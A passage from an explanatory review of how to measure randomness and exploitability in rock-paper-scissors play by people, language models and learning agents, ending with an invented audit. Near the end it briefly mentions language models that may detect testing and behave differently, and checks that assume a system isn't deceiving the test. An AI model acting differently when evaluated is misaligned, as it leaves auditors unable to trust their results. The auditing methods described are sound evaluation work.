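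Researchers can still count the phrases in any sequence and compare the count with simulated random play, because random play is stationary. A low count is therefore evidence against randomness even if the player kept changing. But researchers can't use the count to forecast how predictable the player will be next.

An adapting opponent can make the assumption false even if the player's own rule never changes. For example, a player who always plays the move that beats the opponent's most common recent move will play mostly Paper while the opponent favours Rock, and mostly Rock once the opponent turns to Scissors. When both players adapt, each responds to the other's changes. *A Dynamic ACT-R Model of Simple Games* simulates this with players who use remembered sequences of moves to predict the next one, and treats the pair as a single system. *Zero Sum Games As Distributed Cognitive Systems*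 reports, from neural networks and human players, that a pair can show properties that neither player has alone.

Many experiments on people can't show much about this problem because they avoid it. *Formalizing Opponent Modeling with the Rock, Paper, Scissors Game* points out that most of them use a random computer opponent or keep reshuffling the human opponents, so players have nobody to adapt to. When two people play each other for long, they probably keep trying to exploit each other, and *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement* suggests that no stable strategy then does better than chance.

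### A player who changes favourites

Suppose a player chooses Rock with probability 1/2 and the other moves with probability 1/4 each for 100 rounds. For the next 100 rounds the player favours Paper just as strongly, and for the last 100, Scissors. Over the whole match, each move has an average probability of

(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4) / 3 = 1/3

The pooled single-move entropy is therefore 1.585 bits, the maximum. But an opponent who knows the current block can switch from Paper to Scissors to Rock as the blocks change, and gain an average of 0.25 points a round, or 75 over the match.

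Tests of order detect very little of this. The player repeats the previous move 37.5% of the time instead of 33.3%, which gives a mean run length of 1.6, usually within the random range for 300 moves. The pooled conditional entropy given the last move is 1.579 bits. The extra repeats come only from the changing favourite, since within each block every move is independent of the one before. A researcher who noticed them might wrongly conclude that the player has a slight habit of repeating.

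How exploitable this player is in practice also depends on how quickly the opponent discards old moves. An opponent who always plays Paper gains about 25 points in the first block, breaks even in the second and loses 25 in the third. One who counts every move since the start does no better, because with typical counts Paper remains the best response to the full tally until the match ends. One who counts only the last 30 moves would win about 50 points by a rough calculation.

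### Windows and their errors

A researcher can address this by computing the entropy separately for short stretches, or windows, of the match. Any window within one block has a true entropy of 1.5 bits, so the windows show the unevenness that pooling hides. They don't show when the favourite move switches, because the entropy is 1.5 bits whichever move is the favourite. To find the switches, the researcher also has to plot the share of each move.

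Short windows make every player look more predictable. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) proves that entropy computed from observed frequencies is too low on average. With K possible moves and N observations, the shortfall in bits is about

(K − 1) / (2N ln 2)

For three moves this is 1.44/N, so a perfectly random player averages about 1.5 bits in windows of 17 moves. That is also the true entropy of the player with a favourite. The estimates also vary widely around their average. The table gives approximate values for windows within a single block.

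| Window length | Random player, average | Random player, lowest 5% are below | Player with a favourite, average | Share of that player's windows below the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.51 | 1.37 | 1.43 | about 25% |
| 50 | 1.56 | 1.50 | 1.47 | about 60% |
| 100 | 1.57 | 1.54 | 1.49 | about 90% |

The Miller–Madow correction, described in *Entropy estimators for Markovian sequences* (2023), adds the expected shortfall back to the entropy estimate, taking K as the number of different moves that occurred. It removes most of the average error but does not reduce the scatter. The correction can be as large as 0.58 bits in *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026), which estimates a language model's uncertainty from five answers at a time.

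Longer windows are less noisy but more likely to include a change in strategy. If a player favours Rock for half a window and Paper for the other half, the window's entropy is 1.56 bits, which is closer to the 1.58 bits of random play than either half alone. Searching through many windows also produces false alarms, just as running many tests does. The researcher can allow for this by running the same search on simulated random matches and comparing the lowest entropy in the real match with the lowest in each simulated one.

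Arai and colleagues used very short windows to look for changes in people's habits. Averaged over whole matches, players made each possible response to the last round about a third of the time. The researchers then tracked 54 simple rules, such as moving up after a win, over every three consecutive occasions when each could have applied. They counted a rule as part of a player's repertoire if the player seemed to follow it for longer than in nearly all shuffled copies of the match.

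This method estimated that people changed rules about 80 times a match. Their results against the learning program improved abruptly around those changes, presumably because the program was still predicting the old rule. The estimate is probably too high, because the method found about 38 changes in simulated players who had made about 27, and at least one change in 34% of simulated random matches. The improvement in results is better evidence that people changed rules, since it nearly disappeared in random play once the researchers had simulated enough matches. Even with these changes, the players lost on average.

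### Does a human opponent make people more random?

Kim and colleagues proposed that adaptation could raise complexity. If one player overuses Rock, the other may play Paper more often, which should lead the first player to play Rock less. If the players keep adjusting in this way without settling into a cycle, both should use the three moves more evenly.

Nine people played each other in all 36 possible pairings, three times each, giving 108 matches of 300 rounds and 216 individual sequences. For comparison, people had played 300-round sets against a computer that chose at random, and their highest Lempel–Ziv count was 84. Against other people, most counts were between about 78 and 83, but fourteen sequences scored 84 and six scored higher, up to 86. Kim and colleagues conclude that playing another person sometimes produces complexity that playing a random generator does not.

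The figure of 84 is the highest score of a person facing the generator, not the generator's own score, although the captions call it the "empirical RNG threshold". A typical random sequence of this length probably scores a little over 80 with the same program. Most of the human sequences were therefore close to what a generator would produce, and the six highest scores don't show that anybody was more random than a generator.

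A comparison of two maximums also depends heavily on how many sequences each condition had. The human matches supplied 216. Kim and colleagues don't state the number for the other condition, only that each participant played three sets, which would make 27 sequences if the same nine people took part. Six of the 216 sequences (2.8%) scored above 84, so 27 sequences drawn from the same distribution would have a 47% chance of containing none above 84. It would take more than 100 sequences to bring that chance below 5%. The six high scores are therefore weak evidence that a human opponent made any difference.

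The paper's other analysis tests directly whether players respond to each other. Its "sensitivity" score for each round is 1 if the player chooses the move that beats the opponent's most frequent move over the last 1 to 10 rounds, and 0 otherwise. A player who ignored the opponent would average 0.333. The actual averages were between 0.336 and 0.342, so people countered each other's most frequent moves only slightly more often than chance.

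Kim and colleagues then tested whether a sensitive move by player i was followed by more even play from opponent j. They fitted the equation

average of Hⱼ over the next three rounds = β₀ + β₁Sᵢ(t) + β₂Hⱼ(t) + error

where Sᵢ(t) is the 1 or 0 for the player's move and Hⱼ(t) is the entropy of the opponent's recent moves. Including the current entropy matters, because an uneven stretch has more room to become even. The coefficient β₁ was 0.019 bits when the entropy covered ten moves and 0.046 when it covered five. Both effects are small. With about 62,000 rounds, their p-values were below 10⁻¹⁷, but these are probably too optimistic. The calculation allowed for links between rounds of the same sequence, but not for two sequences coming from the same match or 24 from the same person.

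The association could also arise without the players reacting to each other. To check, Kim and colleagues used circular shifts, moving the opponent's record forward or back by some number of rounds and wrapping the end around to the start. This preserves nearly all the order within each player's moves but pairs each move with something the opponent did in a different round. The shift should weaken the association if it comes from real-time reactions.

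Across all rounds, the real and shifted coefficients were nearly the same on average. The average difference was about −0.0001, and only 54 to 55% of the sequences had a larger coefficient in the real match. This weakens the evidence from the regression, because it suggests that most of the association would have appeared even between players who were not responding to each other.

The result was clearer when the opponent's last ten moves were uneven, such as seven Rocks, two Papers and one Scissors. In those 7,466 rounds, the coefficient was 0.014 in the real matches and averaged 0.002 in the shifted ones (p = 0.007). This fits the proposed mechanism, since a player can counter an opponent's favourite move only if the opponent has one. But the researchers turned to this analysis after finding no reliable effect in several broader ones, including one that split the rounds at the median entropy,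 and the result held only when they pooled the rounds from all sequences. The effect is a reasonable hypothesis for a new experiment, and Kim and colleagues suggest one in which a computer is programmed to change its favourite move between blocks.

### Telling habits from reactions

Shifting the opponent's record is useful well beyond this experiment. Suppose a player always chooses the move that would have beaten the opponent's previous one. In the real match, this rule fits every round after the first. If the opponent plays randomly, the rule fits only about a third of the rounds after the shift, so the player must have been reacting to the opponent. A tendency to overuse Rock would be the same with or without the shift.

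Adaptation makes the method's weaknesses worse. When behaviour changes slowly, a small shift leaves the records partly aligned, as *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) notes about brain recordings. With blocks of 100 rounds, a shift of ten rounds still pairs 90% of each block with the right part of the match. Short records may not allow enough larger shifts. Wrapping also joins the last round to the first, and *Tablet-Camera Iris Landmarks and EEG/PPG-Derived Arousal Indices During Naturalistic Reading* points out that a slow drift creates an artificial jump there.

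Yuan and Shou (2024), in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*, offer a version that avoids wrapping. The researcher cuts r rounds from each end of one player's record and slides the other player's record past it, from r rounds early to r rounds late. If B of the 2r + 1 alignments, including the real one, show a link at least as strong as the real one does, the test statistic is

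u = B / (r + 1)

The divisor is r + 1 instead of 2r + 1 because neighbouring shifts are nearly copies of each other. With r = 50 in a 300-round match, the smallest possible u is 1/51, or about 0.02. Yuan and Shou prove that if the players are independent, u is 0.05 or below at most 5% of the time, provided the record being shifted is stationary. Two learning players may not meet that condition. If both drift from Rock towards Paper over a match, their records will fit best when aligned, even if neither is watching the other.

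Conditional entropy gives a measure of how much a player reacts. The quantity, known as transfer entropy, is

T = H(next move | own past) − H(next move | own past and opponent's past)

If T is zero, adding the opponent's past moves to the player's own doesn't improve predictions of the player's next move. If the player always chooses the move that would have beaten a random opponent's last move, T is 1.585 bits, the maximum for three moves. *Transfer Entropy Rate Through Lempel-Ziv Complexity* (2019) estimates T from phrase counts, so it doesn't require a fixed length of history.

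It is important to use only the opponent's past moves, not the full record. *Predictability of social interactions* (2013) uses a simpler calculation, subtracting the Lempel–Ziv complexity of one record from that of the two combined. This measures how strongly the records are linked, but not who is reacting to whom. If a player chooses at random and the opponent always copies the player's last move, the opponent's full record contains every move the player made, one round late. The simpler calculation would then put the player's conditional entropy near zero, although the player is impossible to exploit. Transfer entropy correctly gives zero for the player and 1.585 bits for the opponent.

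Such reactions probably decide real matches. In the 58 human pairs that *Formalizing Opponent Modeling with the Rock, Paper, Scissors Game* analyses, the winning margins were best explained by the players' preference for staying, moving up or moving down, and by how far their moves depended on the opponent's previous move. A test of one player's record alone would miss much of that dependence.

Neither method works when the players are locked in a rigid joint cycle. If both repeat Rock, Paper, Scissors, every third shift reproduces the original match exactly. Each player's own past also predicts the next move perfectly, so T is zero. The record can't show whether either player is reacting to the other, because they never break the cycle.

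### Reading a falling score

Suppose an agent starts a match with nearly random moves, then begins to play Paper 70% of the time and the other two moves 15% each. Its entropy falls from about 1.58 bits to 1.18, and its Lempel–Ziv complexity falls too. The agent may have slipped into a bad habit, or it may have found a habit in its opponent and started exploiting it.

If the opponent is now playing Rock 60% of the time and the other moves 20% each, the agent gains an average of 0.22 points a round. If the opponent favours Scissors by the same margin, the agent loses 0.22. The agent's own moves can be identical in the two matches, so no test of those moves could tell the matches apart, but the payoffs differ by 44 points over 100 rounds. Chance typically moves a 100-round score by about 8 points, so a gap this large would be easy to detect. A smaller effect, such as a loss of 0.05 points a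 round, takes about 1,000 rounds to distinguish from bad luck.

The record of both players' moves shows why the agent is winning or losing. An agent that is exploiting an opponent should start favouring Paper after the opponent starts favouring Rock, and return to even play when the opponent does. Some losses are normal, because even a good learner will keep answering the opponent's old favourite for a while after it changes, just as the opponent who counted the last 30 moves did. An agent that keeps playing Paper long after the opponent has switched to Scissors has a more serious fault.

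In both matches above, an opponent who knew the agent's current mix could gain an average of 0.55 points per round by always playing Scissors. You can't tell from payoffs against a random opponent whether the Paper habit is dangerous, and it can be dangerous even when the agent has a winning record.

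## How can an AI agent be audited for exploitable patterns?

An agent can win and still have a dangerous habit, so an audit needs opponents that search for such habits. No published study appears to have carried out a complete audit of this kind, so the six steps below are based on what worked and what went wrong in the experiments on people, language models and reinforcement-learning agents.

1. Fix the agent's configuration: its model, prompt, temperature, tools and memory.
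2. Record matches against random, fixed-pattern and adaptive opponents.
3. Simulate the same matches with a player that uses the equilibrium mix of the game in question.
4. Compare the agent with the simulated player on cheap screening tests: move frequencies, run lengths, conditional entropy and Lempel–Ziv complexity.
5. Train predictors of increasing strength on some of the matches, using both players' moves and the results.
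6. Let the best predictor play new rounds against the agent, and report the points it wins per round with a confidence interval.

Step 6 is the most direct measure because exploitability is a number of points per round. A low complexity score or a predictor that often guesses right doesn't show how much an opponent could win. The screens in step 4 are still useful because they need almost no resources, help identify the habit, and work on old records of an agent that nobody can play against any more.

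### Preparing the matches

The configuration includes whether the agent reasons before it answers. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned first, its answers to alignment tests showed no detectable change, even when three quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. The tests did not involve rock-paper-scissors, but the results are a good reason to audit an agent in every reasoning setting it will use.

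*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature to make results less noisy, because this changes the model's behaviour. For example, an agent that plays Rock 40% of the time and the other moves 30% each loses an average of 0.1 points per round to an opponent who knows these odds. At a temperature of zero, it would always play Rock and lose a full point per round.

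A model behind an online service can also change during the audit. Nakajima (2026), in *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap*, tested for this by repeating a fixed set of ten checks. GPT-4.1 continued to match its original results on all ten, but a Gemini model matched only six or seven, although its name had not changed. Repeating a few such checks before and after the matches takes little effort.

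Each type of opponent tests something different. A random opponent gives the agent nothing to exploit, so any pattern in the agent's play is a habit, not a sensible response. An opponent that plays a fixed pattern and later drops it shows whether the agent returns to even play. An adaptive opponent shows what happens when somebody starts to exploit the agent. An auditor doesn't have to write all these programs, because Lanctot and colleagues' 43 programs are freely available in the OpenSpiel software package. At least one opponent should create unusual situations, such as five Rocks in a row, because some habits appear only then.

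Results against one opponent may not carry over to another. Nakajima had GPT-4.1 play 50-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against several programs. A second-order predictor, which looks for patterns two steps long, won 0.215 points a round, but a first-order one lost 0.118. In earlier matches, GPT-4.1 had almost always changed its move after a loss, but a program that targeted this habit gained only 0.008 points a round, too little to distinguish from zero. An auditor who had tried only the last two programs would have found no exploitable pattern in GPT-4.1's play.

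For step 3, the auditor replaces the agent with software that plays the equilibrium and runs the full set of matches perhaps 1,000 times. In rock-paper-scissors, the software chooses each move with probability one third. In the hiding game described earlier, it chooses Left with probability one eighth. Adaptive opponents must play these simulated matches live because their moves depend on the other player's.

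Simulating the full set also gives the right band for averages. An auditor who reports the agent's mean complexity over ten matches should compare it with simulated ten-match means, not with the band for single sequences that Wong and colleagues used.

### Screening the moves

The screens should include at least one measure for each kind of habit. The auditor can compute conditional entropy separately for each of three conditions: the agent's own last move, the opponent's last move and the last result. Lempel–Ziv complexity can detect longer repeats that the auditor did not think to look for. The auditor should examine unusually high scores as well as low ones.

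Angelike and Musch suggest that one or a few sensitive measures may be better than a large collection. But their best measures detect human habits, and an AI agent may have different habits, such as Gemma 4's exact quotas.

An auditor who runs several screens also has to allow for false alarms, for example with Holm's correction. For six tests at the 5% level, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/6 to count as significant, the next smallest below 0.05/5 and so on, stopping at the first failure. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that compares language models and applies such corrections to every comparison, including those a researcher might be tempted to leave out of the report.

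An agent that passes every screen should still go through steps 5 and 6, because it could lose every round to an opponent who knows its rule. If an agent fails a screen, the auditor can use the result to decide where to look, such as at moves that follow the opponent's Rock.

### Building an opponent that wins

The first predictors can be tables of counts like Brockbank and Vul's. Larger tables can detect more patterns but need more data than small ones. A neural network can use much longer histories. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) describes a rock-paper-scissors program, written by a language model, that combines many predictors, some of which use up to eight earlier moves. The program also estimates how its opponent is predicting its moves.

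It is important to train the predictors on the agent itself, because a predictor that has only seen other players may miss much of what makes this agent predictable. Lanctot and colleagues trained a network on matches between 30 of their programs, and it predicted those programs' moves with 69% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 56% on matches between the other 13 programs.

Each predictor should estimate the probability of every move, then choose the reply with the highest expected points. The auditor should keep all the rounds of a match together when splitting the data into training and test sets. Otherwise a predictor could be trained on some rounds of a match and tested on the rest.

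If no new play is possible, the auditor can test the predictor on the reserved matches by calculating what its replies would have scored. This gives a fair estimate for the situations that came up, but only fresh matches can show how the agent would react to those replies. The agent's habits might disappear when the opponent changes its play, or new ones might appear.

An auditor can also train an opponent directly to win points, without a separate predictor. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) do this with search and reinforcement learning in *Approximate Exploitability*. In games small enough for a computer to calculate exploitability exactly, their estimates converged to the exact value. In larger games, the method learned to exploit an agent trained with AlphaZero, a self-play method known for its strength at chess and Go. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tests a Liar's Poker agent in a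 similar way. The trained opponents won about 1 point a round against an early version of the agent and less against later ones. The later versions were probably harder to exploit, but the opponents may also have missed subtler weaknesses.

The audit also needs testing. Kaplan compares two samples of an unchanged model, which should show no difference, and then measures deliberate changes of known size. In rock-paper-scissors, the auditor can first run all six steps on a software player that chooses at random and should lose nothing on average. The next three test players could choose Rock 37%, 40% and 50% of the time and split the rest evenly between Paper and Scissors, which makes their exploitability about 0.05, 0.10 and 0.25 points a round. Others should have habits that depend on the opponent. If the audit misses a planted habit worth 0.10 points a round, finding no habit in a real agent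 is weak evidence that the agent has none.

### How many rounds does it take?

Against an agent playing the equilibrium, any opponent wins, ties and loses with probability one third each. The average is zero and the variance is

(1/3) × 1² + (1/3) × 0² + (1/3) × (−1)² = 2/3

Suppose the auditor uses a two-sided test at the 5% level and wants an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of g points a round. These two requirements correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors. Miller's sample-size formula for comparing two models becomes simpler here, because the comparison is with a known value, zero:

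n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (2/3) / g² ≈ 5.23/g²

| True gain per round | Rounds needed |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 84 |
| 0.10 | about 520 |
| 0.05 | about 2,100 |
| 0.01 | about 52,000 |

Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many rounds. A single match of 300 rounds can reliably detect a gain of about 0.13 points a round, while in a match of 50 rounds the gain must be about 0.32. The auditor should decide in advance how large a loss would matter and play enough rounds to detect it. These numbers cover only the final test in step 6, and training the predictors takes additional rounds.

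### Mistakes that distort the result

Trying many predictors and reporting the best one can make a safe agent look exploitable. If 20 predictors each play a truly random agent for 300 rounds, the most successful will gain about 0.09 points a round on average, and there is a 40% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant gain. The same effect explains why random play scored 9.3 in Lanctot and colleagues' benchmark. Auditors can avoid this problem by choosing the predictor on one set of matches and scoring it on another, much as Foster did with the two halves of each model's replies.

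Nakajima's study made this mistake in an analysis that assigned 16 personas to GPT-4.1 and tested whether any of them cooperated more when a repeated game was more likely to continue. It searched 32 combinations of persona and wording and counted any that passed as a success. One did, but reviewers pointed out that the test had not corrected for the number of combinations tried. Two corrected versions gave p-values of 0.059 and 0.043, and a stricter one excluded the successful persona altogether. Nakajima no longer counts the result as a finding and plans a new test.

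Pooling different versions of a prompt can hide a habit. In Foster's game with k = 2, the even splits of Gemma 4 and other models came from the order in which the prompt listed the actions. With reasoning, all six models picked the first-listed action as Row at least 96% of the time. An audit of rock-paper-scissors should therefore report results separately for each order of the moves in the prompt. Pooled results are appropriate only if the order also varies in real use and opponents can't find out which order the agent received.

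Rounds from the same match may also be related. The agent might settle into a strong habit in one match and a weak one in another, so 300 rounds from one match give a less precise estimate of its average loss than 300 rounds from many matches. Miller found that allowing for related questions in a reading test tripled the standard error. If an opponent's true gain varies between matches with a standard deviation of 0.08 points a round, the standard error for one 300-round match is 0.093, about double the 0.047 that the simple formula gives.

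The remedy is to calculate the interval from the match averages, treating each match as one observation. Many short matches are then better than a few long ones, provided each is long enough for the habit to appear. Even this may not be enough if the agent runs at a temperature of zero and the opponent's program is also deterministic, because twenty matches could then be identical.

This correction matters most for estimating the size of a loss. If the agent plays the equilibrium, every round is independent whatever the opponent does, so the simple formula still gives the right false-alarm rate.

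### What more access makes possible

How much an auditor can find out depends on the kind of access available.

| Access | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Logged moves | Screens, and predictors scored on reserved matches |
| Free queries | New matches, and repeated tests of the same history |
| Token probabilities | The expected loss in each situation, without sampling noise |
| Weights | A copy that stays the same and allows unlimited practice |

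With logs alone, the auditor needs the opponent's moves as well as the agent's, and ideally a record of the configuration.

An auditor who can query the agent freely can change one earlier move and see whether the agent's next choice changes. A simple test is to send the same history twice and check whether the answers match. An agent that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability should give matching answers a third of the time. Foster ran this test on the matching game, where an agent playing Row at equilibrium would give matching answers half the time. GPT-6 Luna's replies matched in 95 to 97% of pairs without a random number tool and in 52 to 53% with one.

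An auditor who can read an agent's token probabilities can need far fewer rounds to find a pattern. Suppose an agent answers without reasoning first and gives Rock a probability of 1/2 and the other moves 1/4 each. The auditor can tell from a single query that the agent would lose an average of 0.25 points to Paper in that situation. Detecting the same loss from the agent's moves takes about 84 rounds. If the agent reasons before answering, the auditor still has to sample its reasoning many times.

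Knowing the agent's action probabilities also makes other methods possible. *OpenHoldem* (2020), which describes a poker benchmark, uses local best response, a method that looks one action ahead and requires access to the agent's strategy. The benchmark's alternative is to train an opponent by reinforcement learning, which only requires playing against the agent.

Access to the weights is most useful for a small agent, such as a reinforcement-learning agent that sees only the last round. A computer can find the agent's move probabilities after each of the nine possible last rounds and calculate the best plan against it exactly, so steps 4 to 6 are unnecessary. For a language model with a whole match in its prompt, there are far too many possible histories to check, even with full access.

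### How far a result reaches

An audit result applies only to the configuration the auditor tested. A new prompt, a different temperature or an updated model can create patterns that weren't present during the audit. Richardeau and colleagues propose that regulators keep a database of audited configurations, so they can reuse an old result if a deployed system's random sequences match those of a configuration in the database. But their method often fails to detect unfamiliar configurations and assumes the system isn't trying to deceive the test.

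A language model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Kaplan found no sign that this affected his results but could not rule it out. Using the real prompt and realistic opponents reduces the risk, but 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors will still not look much like ordinary use.

The gain in step 6 is a lower bound on exploitability, because a better opponent might win more. Against some targets in Lanctot and colleagues' benchmark, the best existing program won only about half as much as an opponent trained specifically to beat them. The interval also applies only to the predictor tested. If the best predictor's interval runs from −0.03 to 0.04 points a round, that predictor probably can't average more than 0.04 in the long run, but another one might win every round.

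### An invented audit

The agent and results in this example are invented. A company has built a language-model agent and wants to know whether an opponent could win more than 0.05 points a round from it. The agent follows a rule that the auditor doesn't know. If the opponent has just played the same move twice in a row, the agent plays the move that beats it with probability 2/3 and each of the other two with probability 1/6. Otherwise, it chooses each move with equal probability.

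The auditor first fixes the model version and the prompt. The temperature is 1, reasoning is off, and the agent has no tools. It sees the current match but has no memory of earlier ones. The agent plays 30 matches of 300 rounds, ten against each type of opponent. The auditor also simulates the full set 1,000 times with an equilibrium player. The table shows the screens for the ten matches against a random opponent, with entropies in bits.

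| Measure | Agent | Middle 95% of simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Rock | 34.1% | 31.6–35.0% |
| Mean run length | 1.53 | 1.46–1.54 |
| Lempel–Ziv score, relative to random | 0.998 | 0.993–1.007 |
| Entropy given agent's last move | 1.582 | 1.581–1.585 |
| Entropy given opponent's last move | 1.546 | 1.581–1.585 |
| Entropy given opponent's last two moves | 1.470 | 1.577–1.583 |

The agent's own moves look random on every measure. The last two rows show that it reacts to the opponent, and that the opponent's last two moves matter more than the last one alone.

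The auditor trains several predictors on six of the ten matches against each type of opponent and tests them on the other four. In the four test matches against the random opponent, a predictor that uses the opponent's last move would have won 0.17 points a round, and one that uses the last two moves would have won 0.16. The simpler predictor therefore seems just as good.

In five trial matches against the agent, however, the simpler predictor gains only 0.01 points a round. After playing Rock, it predicts that the agent will play Paper, so it plays Scissors. It then predicts Rock and plays Paper. It never plays the same move twice in a row, so the agent's habit never appears.

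The second predictor gains 0.12 points a round in its trials. It chooses at random when no move has a clear predicted advantage, so it sometimes repeats a move by chance and can then exploit the agent's response. The auditor notices this and writes a version that repeats every move on purpose, playing Rock, Rock, Scissors, Scissors, Paper, Paper and so on. The repeated move earns nothing on average, but the next one earns 0.5 points.

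This version does best in the trials, so the auditor has it play ten new matches, or 3,000 rounds. It wins an average of 0.24 points a round, with a 95% interval of 0.21 to 0.27 based on the ten match averages. The agent's true exploitability is 0.25, so the audit found nearly all of it. An auditor with only the logs would have estimated about 0.17.

The company changes the agent so that software draws each move at random and the model only passes it on. This is a new configuration, so the auditor repeats the audit. The best predictor now gains 0.01 points a round, with an interval of −0.02 to 0.04. Other predictors might do better, but the new design is easier to check because the auditor can inspect the random number generator and compare the logs to make sure the agent always plays the move it receives.
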